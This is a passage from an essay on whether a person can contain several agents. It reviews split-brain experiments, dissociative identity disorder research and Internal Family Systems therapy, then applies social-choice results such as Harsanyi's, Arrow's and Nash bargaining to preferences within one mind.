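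Neurologists call this an alien or anarchic hand. Wafa (2026), in *Hemispheric disparity theory*, notes that it appears soon after surgery in only some patients and typically affects the non-dominant hand. He thinks it occurs because the dominant hemisphere no longer restrains the other one's movements. This could explain why a hand grabs a shirt just because it is within reach, but it less easily explains why one hand would force down the fingers of the other. Doctors can't reliably predict who will develop the condition, and its mechanism remains unclear, according to *Heterogeneity of trans-callosal structural connectivity and effects on resting state subnetwork integrity*.

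Split-brain patients describe a misbehaving limb, not a second personality. This is some evidence against two agents, but the description comes from the hemisphere that controls speech, so any second agent in the right hemisphere could not contradict it aloud.

### A challenge to the classic account

In *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) questioned whether the hands and the voice are as separate as textbooks claim. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. But they could report, with either hand or in speech, that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. The type of response made no difference, even when they were confident they had seen the object.

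Pinto and his colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious person. *Visual integration across fixation*, a later study from the same group, reports that a patient no longer combined visual information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately.

De Haan and colleagues, who include both Pinto and some of his critics, find that other experiments support part of this picture. Every patient tested so far could detect and locate things across the whole visual field, and nearly all could tell whether two line segments, one on each side, would meet if extended. In another experiment, patients saw faces made of two different halves. They mostly went by the left half when pointing to the matching face, whichever hand they used, and by the right half when naming the face.

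In their review, de Haan and colleagues conclude that perception is largely split while control of action is largely unified, at least under some conditions. There may be two agents who coordinate what the body does, or one agent whose experience is badly integrated, like someone watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. They think the evidence does not yet favour either explanation.

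### How could two hemispheres coordinate?

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms that could produce unified behaviour after a callosotomy, and more than one may contribute. The first is subcortical transfer. Surgeons leave the deeper parts of the brain intact, and some of these connect with both hemispheres. The superior colliculus in the midbrain, for example, receives visual information from both sides and sends it to both. Such a route might carry crude information, such as where a light flashed, but not enough detail to identify a face.

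The second is same-side motor control. Each hemisphere has some control over the upper arm on its own side, so the hemisphere that receives the flash may be able to point with either arm. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, use a patient called J.W. to show how misleading this can be. When researchers showed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the words. But when they showed "hot" and "dog", his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a sausage in a bun. Each hemisphere had apparently guided the hand in turn.

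The third mechanism is cross-cueing, in which activity in one hemisphere produces a cue that the other can detect, such as a tiny movement of the eyes towards a flash. A patient called L.B. could name digits from 2 to 9 that researchers showed to his right hemisphere, but he took longer to name larger ones. He admitted that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Volz and colleagues think that Pinto's patients, who had their operations many years earlier, could have learned to use cues quickly and without noticing.

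If cross-cueing explains the results, unified behaviour does not show only one agent is present. Two people carrying a sofa can also move smoothly by feeling each other's movements. A patient called Joe seemed to cooperate with himself in a similar way. Donald and Valerie MacKay showed a digit to his right hemisphere, and he guessed it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to correct each guess. De Haan and colleagues reply that Joe may have known the digit all along and used the game to find the word for it.

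Volz and colleagues also cite evidence that the hemispheres can search separately. Split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the items were divided evenly between the two sides of the visual field as when all were on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the items were divided. But independent searches for the same target don't show that the hemispheres have different goals, and even a healthy brain runs many unconscious processes independently.

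A better test would be whether the hemispheres choose independently. De Haan and colleagues suggest asking a patient to pick one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner records each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres' choices were unrelated, it would be hard to maintain that only one agent was choosing. Matching choices would be weaker evidence for a single agent, because the hemispheres share a lifetime of experience, as the near-identical ratings from P.S. suggest, and so two agents might often choose alike.

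### One centimetre of fibres

Recent studies show that the hemispheres can stay coordinated when only a small part of the corpus callosum is left. One surgeon meant to cut a man's whole corpus callosum but stopped about a centimetre short because an artery was becoming congested. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) found that patients with some fibres left, including this man, kept widespread coordination between their hemispheres and showed no behavioural signs of disconnection. Complete cuts disrupted that coordination across the brain.

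Bekir and colleagues compared the same man, BT, with three people whose entire corpus callosum had been surgically cut. In one test, the researchers touched a spot on a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to indicate that spot or the matching one on the other hand. A patient who guessed would be right 20–25% of the time.

| Patient | Cut | Months since surgery | Correct on same hand | Correct on other hand |
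|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | Partial | 70 or more | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Complete | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Complete | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Complete | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The surviving fibres connect visual areas, so the researchers had expected BT to do well only on visual tasks. He succeeded on every task they gave him, including naming objects he held in his left hand. Miller and his colleagues think BT's brain rerouted its connections in the six years after surgery. Patients with similar surviving fibres who took such tests within six months of surgery had shown some deficits.

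Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto had reported. They infer that BT differed from the other three patients because of the remaining fibres, since the deeper connections were intact in all four. But BT had also had at least twice as long to recover as any of the others. If it takes years to learn cross-cueing or to make better use of subcortical routes, the other three may improve, and their results need not conflict with Pinto's. The small number of trials is another reason for caution.

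Shared surroundings may also help keep divided hemispheres coordinated. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain* (2026), Santander and colleagues scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and during a film. Activity in the two hemispheres was more synchronised during the film than at rest, even outside the areas that handle sensation and movement. In everyday life, both hemispheres usually receive much the same scene, so they have less reason to act differently than they do in the laboratory.

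### Two thinkers, one person?

The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter thinks we can accept the evidence for both division and unity. In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), she argues that a split-brain patient has two minds, and therefore contains two thinkers, two subjects of experience and two agents. But she holds that the patient is still one person.

Schechter's reason concerns self-consciousness. The thinker who speaks uses "I" for anything that either hemisphere has done. Schechter observes that a patient may ask, "Why did I do that?", but never says of the other hemisphere's action, "She did it". Two people who shared a body would presumably learn to tell each other apart, but the thinkers in a split-brain patient don't seem to, and each thinks of the whole human being as "I".

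The interpreter makes this evidence hard to assess. A patient who invents a reason for choosing the shovel would say "I" whether or not another agent had chosen it. His words show how he thinks of himself, which matters if being a person depends partly on self-conception, but they don't show how many agents there are. Thomas Nagel suggested in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits these patients, and de Haan and colleagues leave open the possibility that two agents share some experiences and decisions but not others.

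### Does an intact brain also contain two agents?

Finding two agents after split-brain surgery would not show that there were two before it, even though the surgery only cuts connections. Cutting a bar magnet in half produces two magnets, but it doesn't follow that the bar was two magnets all along. Similarly, what a hemisphere can do alone is a poor guide to what it does as part of a connected brain.

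BT's results weaken the inference further. If a centimetre of fibres can be enough for information to reach both hemispheres, then in a brain with an intact corpus callosum, one hemisphere should rarely be able to act on information that the other lacks. LeDoux and colleagues asked whether conflicts like those in P.S. also occur between systems in a normal brain, but their experiment could not test this because it depended on keeping the flashed words from one hemisphere.

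An ordinary smoker's conflict between craving cigarettes and resolving to quit does not appear to follow the division between hemispheres. Nicotine reaches both hemispheres, and both have taken part in years of buying and smoking cigarettes. If a surgeon cut her corpus callosum, we would have no particular reason to expect the craving to be in one hemisphere and the resolution to quit in the other.

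But people with intact brains do give mistaken explanations of their own choices. *Reason and less* gives the example of an employer who picks the more attractive of two equally good candidates and then cites the candidate's qualifications. The paper cautions that her explanation may be more different from a split-brain patient's invention than similar to it. The employer saw both candidates and failed to notice how their looks affected her, so explaining her mistake doesn't require a second agent who made the choice.

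## Do dissociative conditions show several agents in one brain?

A split-brain patient uses "I" for whatever either hemisphere has done. People with dissociative identity disorder (DID) have not had their hemispheres surgically separated, but they may say that someone else did what their own body did an hour ago. Taken literally, these reports would mean that one intact brain can contain several agents who take turns.

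DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines dissociative identity disorder (DID) by two or more distinct identity states that disrupt a person's sense of self, memory and behaviour. The person must also have memory gaps beyond ordinary forgetting, and the symptoms must cause distress or impair daily life. The older definition in the World Health Organization's ICD-10 came closer to describing subagents. According to *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder*, it required each personality to have its own memories, preferences and behaviour, and to take full control repeatedly.

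Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, cite an estimate that 1.5% of American adults have DID in a given year. *Chronic complex dissociative disorders and borderline personality disorder* reports about 1% across general-population studies. Estimates for psychiatric patients range from 0.4% to 14%, apparently because researchers use different samples and interviews.

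### Trauma or suggestion?

According to the trauma model, DID begins as a way of surviving severe abuse or neglect in early childhood, especially in children with an inherited tendency to dissociate. In one version, called structural dissociation, trauma stops the child's personality from becoming integrated. Some identities keep the traumatic memories and the urge to fight, flee or freeze, while others go to work or look after children and know nothing of the trauma. This version predicts real memory barriers between identities, as well as bodily differences that an actor couldn't easily copy.

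According to the sociocognitive model, people with real psychological problems look for an explanation and find one in films, books or therapy. Someone with unstable moods may come to regard each mood as a separate identity, and a therapist who asks to speak to "the other one" may strengthen that belief. The model predicts that identities will follow cultural expectations and that memory will be intact despite reported amnesia. Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Fact or Factitious?*, describe the model as treating DID as a simulation. But Bachrach and Huntjens point out that the model is compatible with patients sincerely believing in their identities and suffering from genuine complaints.

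The two models have moved closer together. Both now include several contributing causes. In newer sociocognitive accounts, patients may have experienced childhood trauma, but it isn't treated as a direct cause of DID. The cause of DID doesn't settle how many agents a patient contains, because trauma could lead one agent to believe that she is several people, and suggestion might conceivably lead a brain to keep some of its memories apart.

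### Can one identity use what another has learned?

Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues test amnesia by teaching something to one identity and then examining another that claims not to remember it. In one experiment, an identity learned a list of words, and the patient then switched to an amnesic identity, which learned a second list. Asked to recall words, the amnesic identity produced some from the first list, and two hours later it also recognised words from that list. Kong and colleagues replicated these results in a different group of patients.

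Word lists may be too impersonal to reveal the amnesia patients describe. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, therefore used personal details. Eleven women with DID each chose one identity that remembered a traumatic past and one that didn't. Both identities answered questions about personal details such as their favourite food and best friend. Two weeks later, the amnesic identity memorised three new words, then pressed "yes" when one of them appeared on a screen and "no" for any other word. The "no" words included its own personal details and the other identity's. People usually take slightly longer to reject a word they recognise as personal.

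The researchers gave the same task to healthy women and to amateur actors pretending to have DID. One patient found switching too strenuous and another didn't report the expected amnesia, which left nine patients. The table shows how much longer each group took, on average, to reject personal details than irrelevant words.

| Group | Other identity's details | Own details |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (9) | 26 ms | 30 ms |
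| Actors (23) | 26 ms | 54 ms |
| Healthy women (27) | 3 ms | 32 ms |

The healthy women had no second identity, so the "other identity" words were irrelevant to them. The patients slowed down for the other identity's details almost as much as for their own, which suggests that they recognised both. But their delay for their own details, which should have confirmed that the test worked, was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

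The actors knew the other identity's details and were trying to hide it, yet they showed the same 26 ms delay. The test therefore can't distinguish a patient who conceals what she knows from one who recognises the words without being aware of it. Huntjens and colleagues reply that unconscious recognition should have made the words feel somewhat familiar, but the patients didn't rate them as significantly more relevant to themselves than irrelevant words. However, the average ratings were 3.7 for these words and 2.6 for the irrelevant ones on a nine-point scale, and nine patients may be too few to establish a difference of that size.

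Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues tested conscious recognition more directly in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (2021). Twelve patients listened to one story in each of two identities and imagined themselves in it. They then returned to the first identity and said which sentences they recognised. Actors followed the same procedure, and the researcher testing them didn't know who was acting. The other participants heard either one story or both.

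| Group | Recognised from first story | Recognised from second story |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (12) | 67% | 35% |
| Actors (14) | 83% | 1% |
| Heard first story only (21) | 86% | 2% |
| Heard both stories (20) | 84% | 88% |

The patients recognised far more of the second story than people who had never heard it, so some memory carried over between their identities. But they recognised only about half as much of it as of the first story. The actors, who could win a $50 voucher for the most convincing performance, claimed to recognise almost nothing. In a second experiment, patients carried out tasks in each identity, such as drawing shapes or filling cups. They recognised 79% of the details of the first set of tasks and 38% of the second.

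A *Correction* (2026) raised the standard deviation for the 35% figure from 18 to 36 percentage points. The patients therefore varied widely, and the average may describe few of them well.

Bachrach and Huntjens suggest that patients fail to report some memories because they avoid retrieving them, believing, for instance, that remembering would make them lose control or go crazy. Some researchers on the trauma side now say something similar. ISSTD's *Behavioural and Neurocorrelates of Self-relevance Processing in Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2023), a conference session from a professional society for the study of trauma, recommends "inter-identity avoidance" as probably a better term than "inter-identity amnesia". A single agent can avoid a memory, just as a smoker can avoid thinking about her last medical check-up.

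### Can actors reproduce the brain differences?

Reinders and colleagues compared brain blood flow, heart rate and blood pressure in patients with DID and people simulating it. Eleven patients listened to accounts of a neutral and a traumatic memory, once in a neutral identity and once in a trauma-related one. Eighteen healthy women, ten of them highly prone to fantasy and eight not, acted out the two kinds of identity. Neither group of women convincingly reproduced the differences between the patients' identities.

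Reinders and colleagues concluded that DID does not have a sociocultural origin, but their comparison of patients with women who simulated DID can't establish this. The simulators reported no history of trauma. A patient who hears about abuse she remembers may react differently from someone pretending to remember it, even if neither contains more than one agent. The sociocognitive model also doesn't imply that a healthy volunteer can quickly learn to imitate beliefs that a patient has held for years.

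Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder*, added a control group of traumatised people. They scanned 14 women with DID, 14 actors, 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 14 healthy people. Participants saw words chosen for them individually and judged whether each applied to them. In another task they only looked for a capital letter, as in "asSault", so they weren't deliberately considering what the word meant.

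The patients responded more slowly than the other groups and had more activity in some frontal and parietal areas. Strouza and colleagues interpret this as effortful avoidance of trauma-related knowledge and as support for the authenticity of DID. But differences between patients and other people don't show that a patient contains two agents. The comparison between a patient's identities matters more for that question, and the patients' response times did not differ significantly between identities when the researchers compared types of word. Some of the brain results also met only a lenient statistical threshold, uncorrected for the number of comparisons.

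Many of these imaging studies reuse the same samples of 11 or 32 patients, according to *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2026), so their results are not all independent evidence. In many studies, every patient also had PTSD or had recovered from it. Bachrach and Huntjens cite reviews that found no reliable biological marker of dissociation.

### A woman who could see in only some identities

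One case seems to show a much sharper difference between identities. *Sight and blindness in the same person* (Strasburger and Waldvogel, 2015) describes a woman whose doctors had believed for 15 years that brain damage had made her blind. *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain* (Neuroskeptic, 2015) reports that the apparent blindness followed an accident when she was 20. During psychotherapy for DID she regained her sight, at first in only a few identities.

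The researchers recorded visual evoked potentials, the electrical responses that a changing image normally produces in the brain's visual areas. The responses were absent when she was in a blind identity and normal when she was in a seeing one, and she could switch between the two within seconds. Strasburger and Waldvogel suggest that other parts of her brain suppressed signals early in the visual pathway.

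This is better evidence of a difference in information than a patient's own report, because the measurement doesn't depend on what she says. But people can weaken the response by letting an image go out of focus, and the finding comes from one patient. *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder* (Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues, 2010) had already reported on the same woman, so neither paper replicates the other. Even if her brain did block the signals, the blind identity need not have been a separate agent, because one agent can lose access to information and regain it, as people do when they forget a name and then remember it.

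### Internal Family Systems

Few people are diagnosed with DID, but Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, treats everyone's mind as a set of parts. Sotala borrowed his exiles, managers and firefighters from it. Exiles carry painful feelings such as shame, managers try to prevent anything from arousing those feelings, and firefighters seek quick relief when the feelings arise anyway.

A therapist might tell a smoker that one part of her, a "manager", makes her promise to quit, that another, a "firefighter", lights a cigarette after an argument, and that both protect a third, an "exile", that feels worthless. The therapist would encourage her to approach each part with curiosity and compassion, ask what it fears, and help the exile so that the other two can relax. The therapy attributes this compassionate attitude to a "Self" that is not one of the parts.

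Evidence that Internal Family Systems therapy works is still limited. In a 2013 trial, Nancy Shadick and colleagues randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to the therapy or to education about their illness. Those who had the therapy reported less pain and better physical function afterwards. But they also received more personal attention, which may have helped them even without any talk of parts.

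Studies of patients with PTSD are at an earlier stage. Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, treated ten adults with both PTSD and a substance use disorder. The study had no control group and mainly tested whether the treatment was practical and acceptable. Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, studied 30 patients in a similar programme and described the evidence for its efficacy as preliminary.

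Critics worry that the therapy creates the parts it claims to find. If a therapist asks how old a part is and what it wants, a cooperative client can supply an answer on the spot, much as the split-brain patient explained the shovel. Therapists' beliefs about memory could make this more harmful, because a therapist who expects to find hidden memories may encourage a client to mistake an imagined scene for a memory. In the survey *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs*, ten of the roughly 15 Internal Family Systems therapists who answered the question (66%) agreed that dissociative amnesia prevents people from recalling trauma. That sample is too small to represent the profession, and the survey doesn't show how often therapists encourage such mistakes.

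Even if talking to parts helps people, it doesn't follow that the parts are agents. A bereaved man may feel better after writing a letter to his dead mother, though she can't read it. A smoker who calls her craving "a part of me" may feel less ashamed of it and find it easier to think about what sets it off. This explanation requires only one agent, who changes how she regards her own feelings, and it fits Ally and colleagues' interest in self-judgement and shame.

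Treatments for DID show why we can't infer the existence of parts from a therapy's success. The older treatment encourages cooperation between identities, and its effects on dissociative symptoms have been small at best. Schema therapy instead teaches patients to regard their identities as "modes", emotional states of a kind everyone has. Bachrach and Huntjens report that six of eight patients in one study no longer met the criteria for DID after schema therapy. Huntjens led the study, which is still in preparation and had no separate control group. But even a large success in a well-controlled study wouldn't prove that identities are only modes, just as success with Internal Family Systems wouldn't prove that parts are agents.

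### Do identities have goals of their own?

The evidence is strongest for separate self-descriptions. Many patients sincerely describe themselves as several people, but Bachrach and Huntjens cite research using indirect tests that found no corresponding difference in how patients' self-concept was organised. The evidence for separate memories is weaker, because information passes between identities, though often incompletely. The parts in Internal Family Systems are self-descriptions too, since therapists learn about them from what clients say.

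None of these studies tested whether identities have separate goals. A patient may report that one identity wants to keep her job and another wants to hide, but one person can want different things when calm and when frightened. Identities that take turns also resemble the smoker's Sunday and Monday preferences more than they resemble subagents that compete at the same moment. Marsh and colleagues excluded three volunteers from their story experiment because a third identity interfered with the test. Such interference would be closer to competition between subagents, but the researchers did not investigate it.

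A small game could test whether two identities have separate goals and separate memories. One identity would hide a voucher that only it could spend, and another identity, which claimed amnesia, would win the voucher by finding it. If their memories were separate, the second identity would have to search at random. The recognition results suggest that some patients would do better than chance. If a patient did badly even though other tests showed that she remembered the hiding place, that would be some evidence that one identity was protecting the voucher from the other, or that the patient was acting as she believed two identities should.

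## Can a mind made of several subagents choose coherently?

None of the evidence so far establishes that a person contains several subagents. Even if she did, her choices might not reveal it, because some groups choose exactly as one agent would. Others have circular preferences, change their minds or refuse to switch from the option they already have. How a group chooses depends on how it combines its members' preferences.

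### Adding up the parts

A person with n parts could add up their ratings, as the modular learner built by Dulberg and colleagues did. She would then always choose the option x that maximises

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where each u is one part's utility function and each w is a fixed weight. W gives every outcome one number. The expected value of a sum is also the sum of the expected values, so she ranks gambles by their expected utility. She therefore satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, however much her parts disagree.

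In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a converse. He assumed that everyone involved uses the same probabilities. For a divided person, his conditions would be:

- Each part satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The person as a whole satisfies them.
- If every part is indifferent between two gambles, so is the person.

Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of her parts' utility functions, plus a constant. Under the indifference condition, her utility depends only on the parts' expected utilities, and the axioms imply that this dependence is linear. All the weights are positive if she also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one part prefers it and no part prefers the other.

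The assumption about probabilities is strong for subagents, which by definition have their own information. Suppose one part gains 1 from an outing if the day is dry and loses 1 if it is wet, and the other part's values are the reverse. If the first part expects a dry day and the second expects a wet one, both want to go. But with equal weights, their values sum to 0 in either weather, so the sum does not reflect the preference they share.

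### A majority vote among drives

Adding also requires a common scale for the strength of the parts' preferences. If only their rankings are available, the person might go with the majority. Suppose she is tired, hungry and lonely, and has to choose between a nap (A), a meal alone (B) and dinner with friends (C). Her drives rank them as follows:

- Tiredness: A, B, C
- Hunger: B, C, A
- Loneliness: C, A, B

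Two of the three drives favour the nap over the meal alone, two favour the meal alone over dinner with friends, and two favour dinner with friends over the nap. Each drive ranks the options consistently, but her preferences run in a circle, which exposes her to a money pump. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same problem among voters in 1785.

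In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May looked for such cycles in individuals. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners described by three criteria.

| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| y | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| z | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

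The students saw only two partners at a time and could not declare a tie. Seventeen of them, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. In each pair they chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria.

All 17 cycles ran in the direction that majority voting predicts, whereas students who tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles in both directions equally often. The percentage alone means little, because those coin tosses would also produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

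The other 45 students had consistent rankings, and cycles in other experiments have often failed to recur. In a study Arnold Rose published in 1957, 74 students compared every pair of crimes in a list of 13 and judged which was more serious. More than 90% of the cycles in their answers were different two months later, and Rose attributed most of the cycles to carelessness. May's result is therefore better evidence that some people sometimes choose by counting criteria than that they have lasting circular preferences. His criteria were also standards that one person can apply, not parts of a person with their own goals.

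### Arrow's theorem within one person

Replacing majority voting with another rule does not necessarily help. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of conditions, and in 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied his theorem to a single decision-maker, whom they compared to Goethe's Faust. For a person with several drives, the conditions are:

- The rule works whatever rankings the drives have.
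- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If every drive prefers one option to another, so does the person.
- How she ranks two options depends only on how her drives rank those two.
- No single drive always gets its way.

If there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all five.

Some of these conditions are less compelling for a person than for a society. The condition against dictatorship, for example, protects citizens from the wrong of being ignored, and a motive such as hunger cannot be wronged. A person still has reason not to let one motive always prevail, since someone who always put hunger first would not live long. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which models a person as combining many social influences, treats Arrow's theorem as a useful constraint. It links the theorem to framing effects, in which people's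 choices change with how the options are presented.

Arrow's rules also use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes Amartya Sen's finding that more rules become possible if we can compare gains and losses across individuals. Such comparisons may be easier within a person than between people, since brain scans suggest that the same areas track the value of many kinds of reward.

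Drives may also conflict less than the theorem allows. In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), Binder treats a person's values as the voters and adapts a condition of Sen's that prevents cycles in majority voting. One way to meet it is for every set of three options to include one that no voter ranks last. If loneliness ranked the meal alone above the nap, no drive would rank the meal alone last, and the majority would put it first, dinner with friends second and the nap third.

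A person whose drives do produce a cycle can sometimes mix the options. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows that Arrow's other main conditions can hold together if the group may mix options and its preferences need not be transitive. The tired, hungry and lonely person could give each activity a one-third chance. This mixture is as likely to give her an activity that most of her drives prefer to the nap as one that most of them like less. The same is true for the other two activities, so none of the three beats the mixture.

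In Steedman and Krause's approach, people can resolve such conflicts in different ways. Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010) explains that Krause calls a person's method of choosing among her rankings her "character".

### Weights that change with arousal

Adding up the subagents' utilities doesn't produce a single agent if the weights change. Suppose smoking is worth 5 to a smoker's craving and −8 to her concern for health, while abstaining is worth 0 to both. If both weights are 1, smoking scores 5 − 8 = −3 and she abstains. If the smell of smoke doubles the weight on craving, smoking scores 2 × 5 − 8 = 2 and she smokes. She has a utility function at each moment, but no single function can rank smoking both below and above abstaining.

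Weights can change without making choices incoherent. A single function can account for thirst if the weight on water depends on how thirsty a person will be when she drinks. Her choices become incoherent when the weight depends on how thirsty she is when she chooses, as with the heroin addicts who offered more for the same later dose while they were craving.

### Vetoes

A group can also lack a utility function because its members block one another. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent who keeps whichever pizza she already has, pepperoni or mushroom, even if offered a small payment to swap. Someone indifferent between the two would accept the payment. She behaves like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any trade that would make it worse off.

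Her preferences are incomplete, so no utility function describes them, but this doesn't make her exploitable. If both members also value money, she only accepts trades that leave neither of them worse off, so no series of trades can leave her with the same pizza and less money.

Wentworth showed that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences without cycles, including preferences that depend on the past. His example is a financial market, where traders who have done well have more influence on what the market as a whole holds. Since people's choices also depend on their past, he suggested that people behave approximately like a committee of utility maximisers.

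The mathematics gives little support to this suggestion. A committee can represent preferences that contain no cycles, regardless of what produces them, so it can also represent a person who has a single set of goals but is undecided about pizza.

### Would subagents give up their vetoes?

Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that members with vetoes can do better by agreeing in advance to give some of them up. They imagine sharing a pizza and accepting a new topping only if both prefer it. Their utilities are:

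| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and they miss the chance to trade the anchovy for pepperoni later. So John promises not to veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. To keep the bargain fair, they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

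Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. John's promise always takes effect, and David's does so two-thirds of the time. Their chances of ending with each topping, out of 64, are:

| Final topping | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 |

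The contract only replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer. They now do as well as a single agent who counts David's utility twice and John's once. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because the members always have a reason to make an agreement that brings them closer to having one utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in their argument. It assumes that both members expect the same offers, and that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. It is also hard to apply to a person's drives, because hunger cannot make a promise or hold another drive to one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution could instead complete an agent's preferences without negotiation among its parts.

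The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that people can shut them down. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he blamed the loss on short-sighted vetoes, not on incompleteness. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent never follows one series of trades if another available series would end better for some member and no worse for the rest. Someone who has mushroom and knows she can trade it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni, must accept the anchovy, though she still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth replied that agents usually don't know which trades are coming. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) contains theorems that support Thornley's position.

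Uncertainty doesn't settle the dispute in Wentworth's favour. An agent who can put probabilities on the offers can compare whole policies, and reject any that she could improve for one member without harming another. If she can also choose between policies at random, every policy she doesn't reject maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. She then behaves like a single agent in that situation. But she can use different weights in the next, so her choices over a lifetime need not fit one utility function.

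### Nash bargaining

Members who give up their vetoes still have to decide how much each of them gets. John Nash proposed a rule for this in 1950. If d₁ and d₂ are what two parties would get if they failed to agree, they should choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

Suppose a smoker's craving and her concern for health bargain over three options, and each would get 0 without an agreement.

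| Option | Craving | Health | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke freely | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| One cigarette a day | 7 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Never smoke | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

An unweighted sum favours smoking freely, and Nash's rule favours one cigarette a day. If we measured health in units half as large, its numbers would double and the sums would become 14, 17 and 14, so the sum would also favour one cigarette a day. The products would all double, so their order would stay the same. Nash's rule therefore needs no exchange rate between the two parts, whereas a sum needs weights to set one.

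However, the result depends on what happens if they don't agree. Suppose she would light up out of habit without an agreement, which is worth 6 to her craving and 0 to her health. Smoking freely then gives a product of 6 × 1 = 6, and one cigarette a day gives 1 × 5 = 5. Never smoking leaves her craving worse off than no agreement would. If these are the only three options, she smokes freely, even though each option is worth the same to each part as before.

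Nash's rule can also make the smoker incoherent about gambles. Suppose one option is worth 1 to her craving and 0 to her health, and another is worth 0 to her craving and 1 to her health. The product is 0 for both options. A coin toss between them gives each part an expected 0.5, for a product of 0.25, so she prefers the toss to either result. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because it values the toss at the average of the two results, which can't be higher than both. Once the coin has landed, the smoker would also rather toss it again than accept the result.

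In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar example against Harsanyi, arguing that a society may reasonably prefer the toss because it gives everyone a fair chance. Within one person, fairness to a motive such as a craving is a much weaker reason to give up coherence.

### Enough rankings can explain any choices

Arrow's framework assumes that one ranking determines the choice from every menu. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes weakening this assumption as a possible way to escape Arrow's theorem. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler studied a person who may use different rankings for different menus.

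One of their examples is someone who does the most moral thing available unless it requires too great a sacrifice, in which case she does whatever suits her best. If she is asked for $20, she gives it. If she is asked for either $20 or a kidney, she finds giving the kidney too great a sacrifice, so she switches to self-interest and gives nothing. No single ranking fits both choices, but a moral ranking and a selfish one together do. Another person might switch to self-interest when even the most moral option available isn't moral enough. A single ranking explains all her choices, even though she sounds just as divided.

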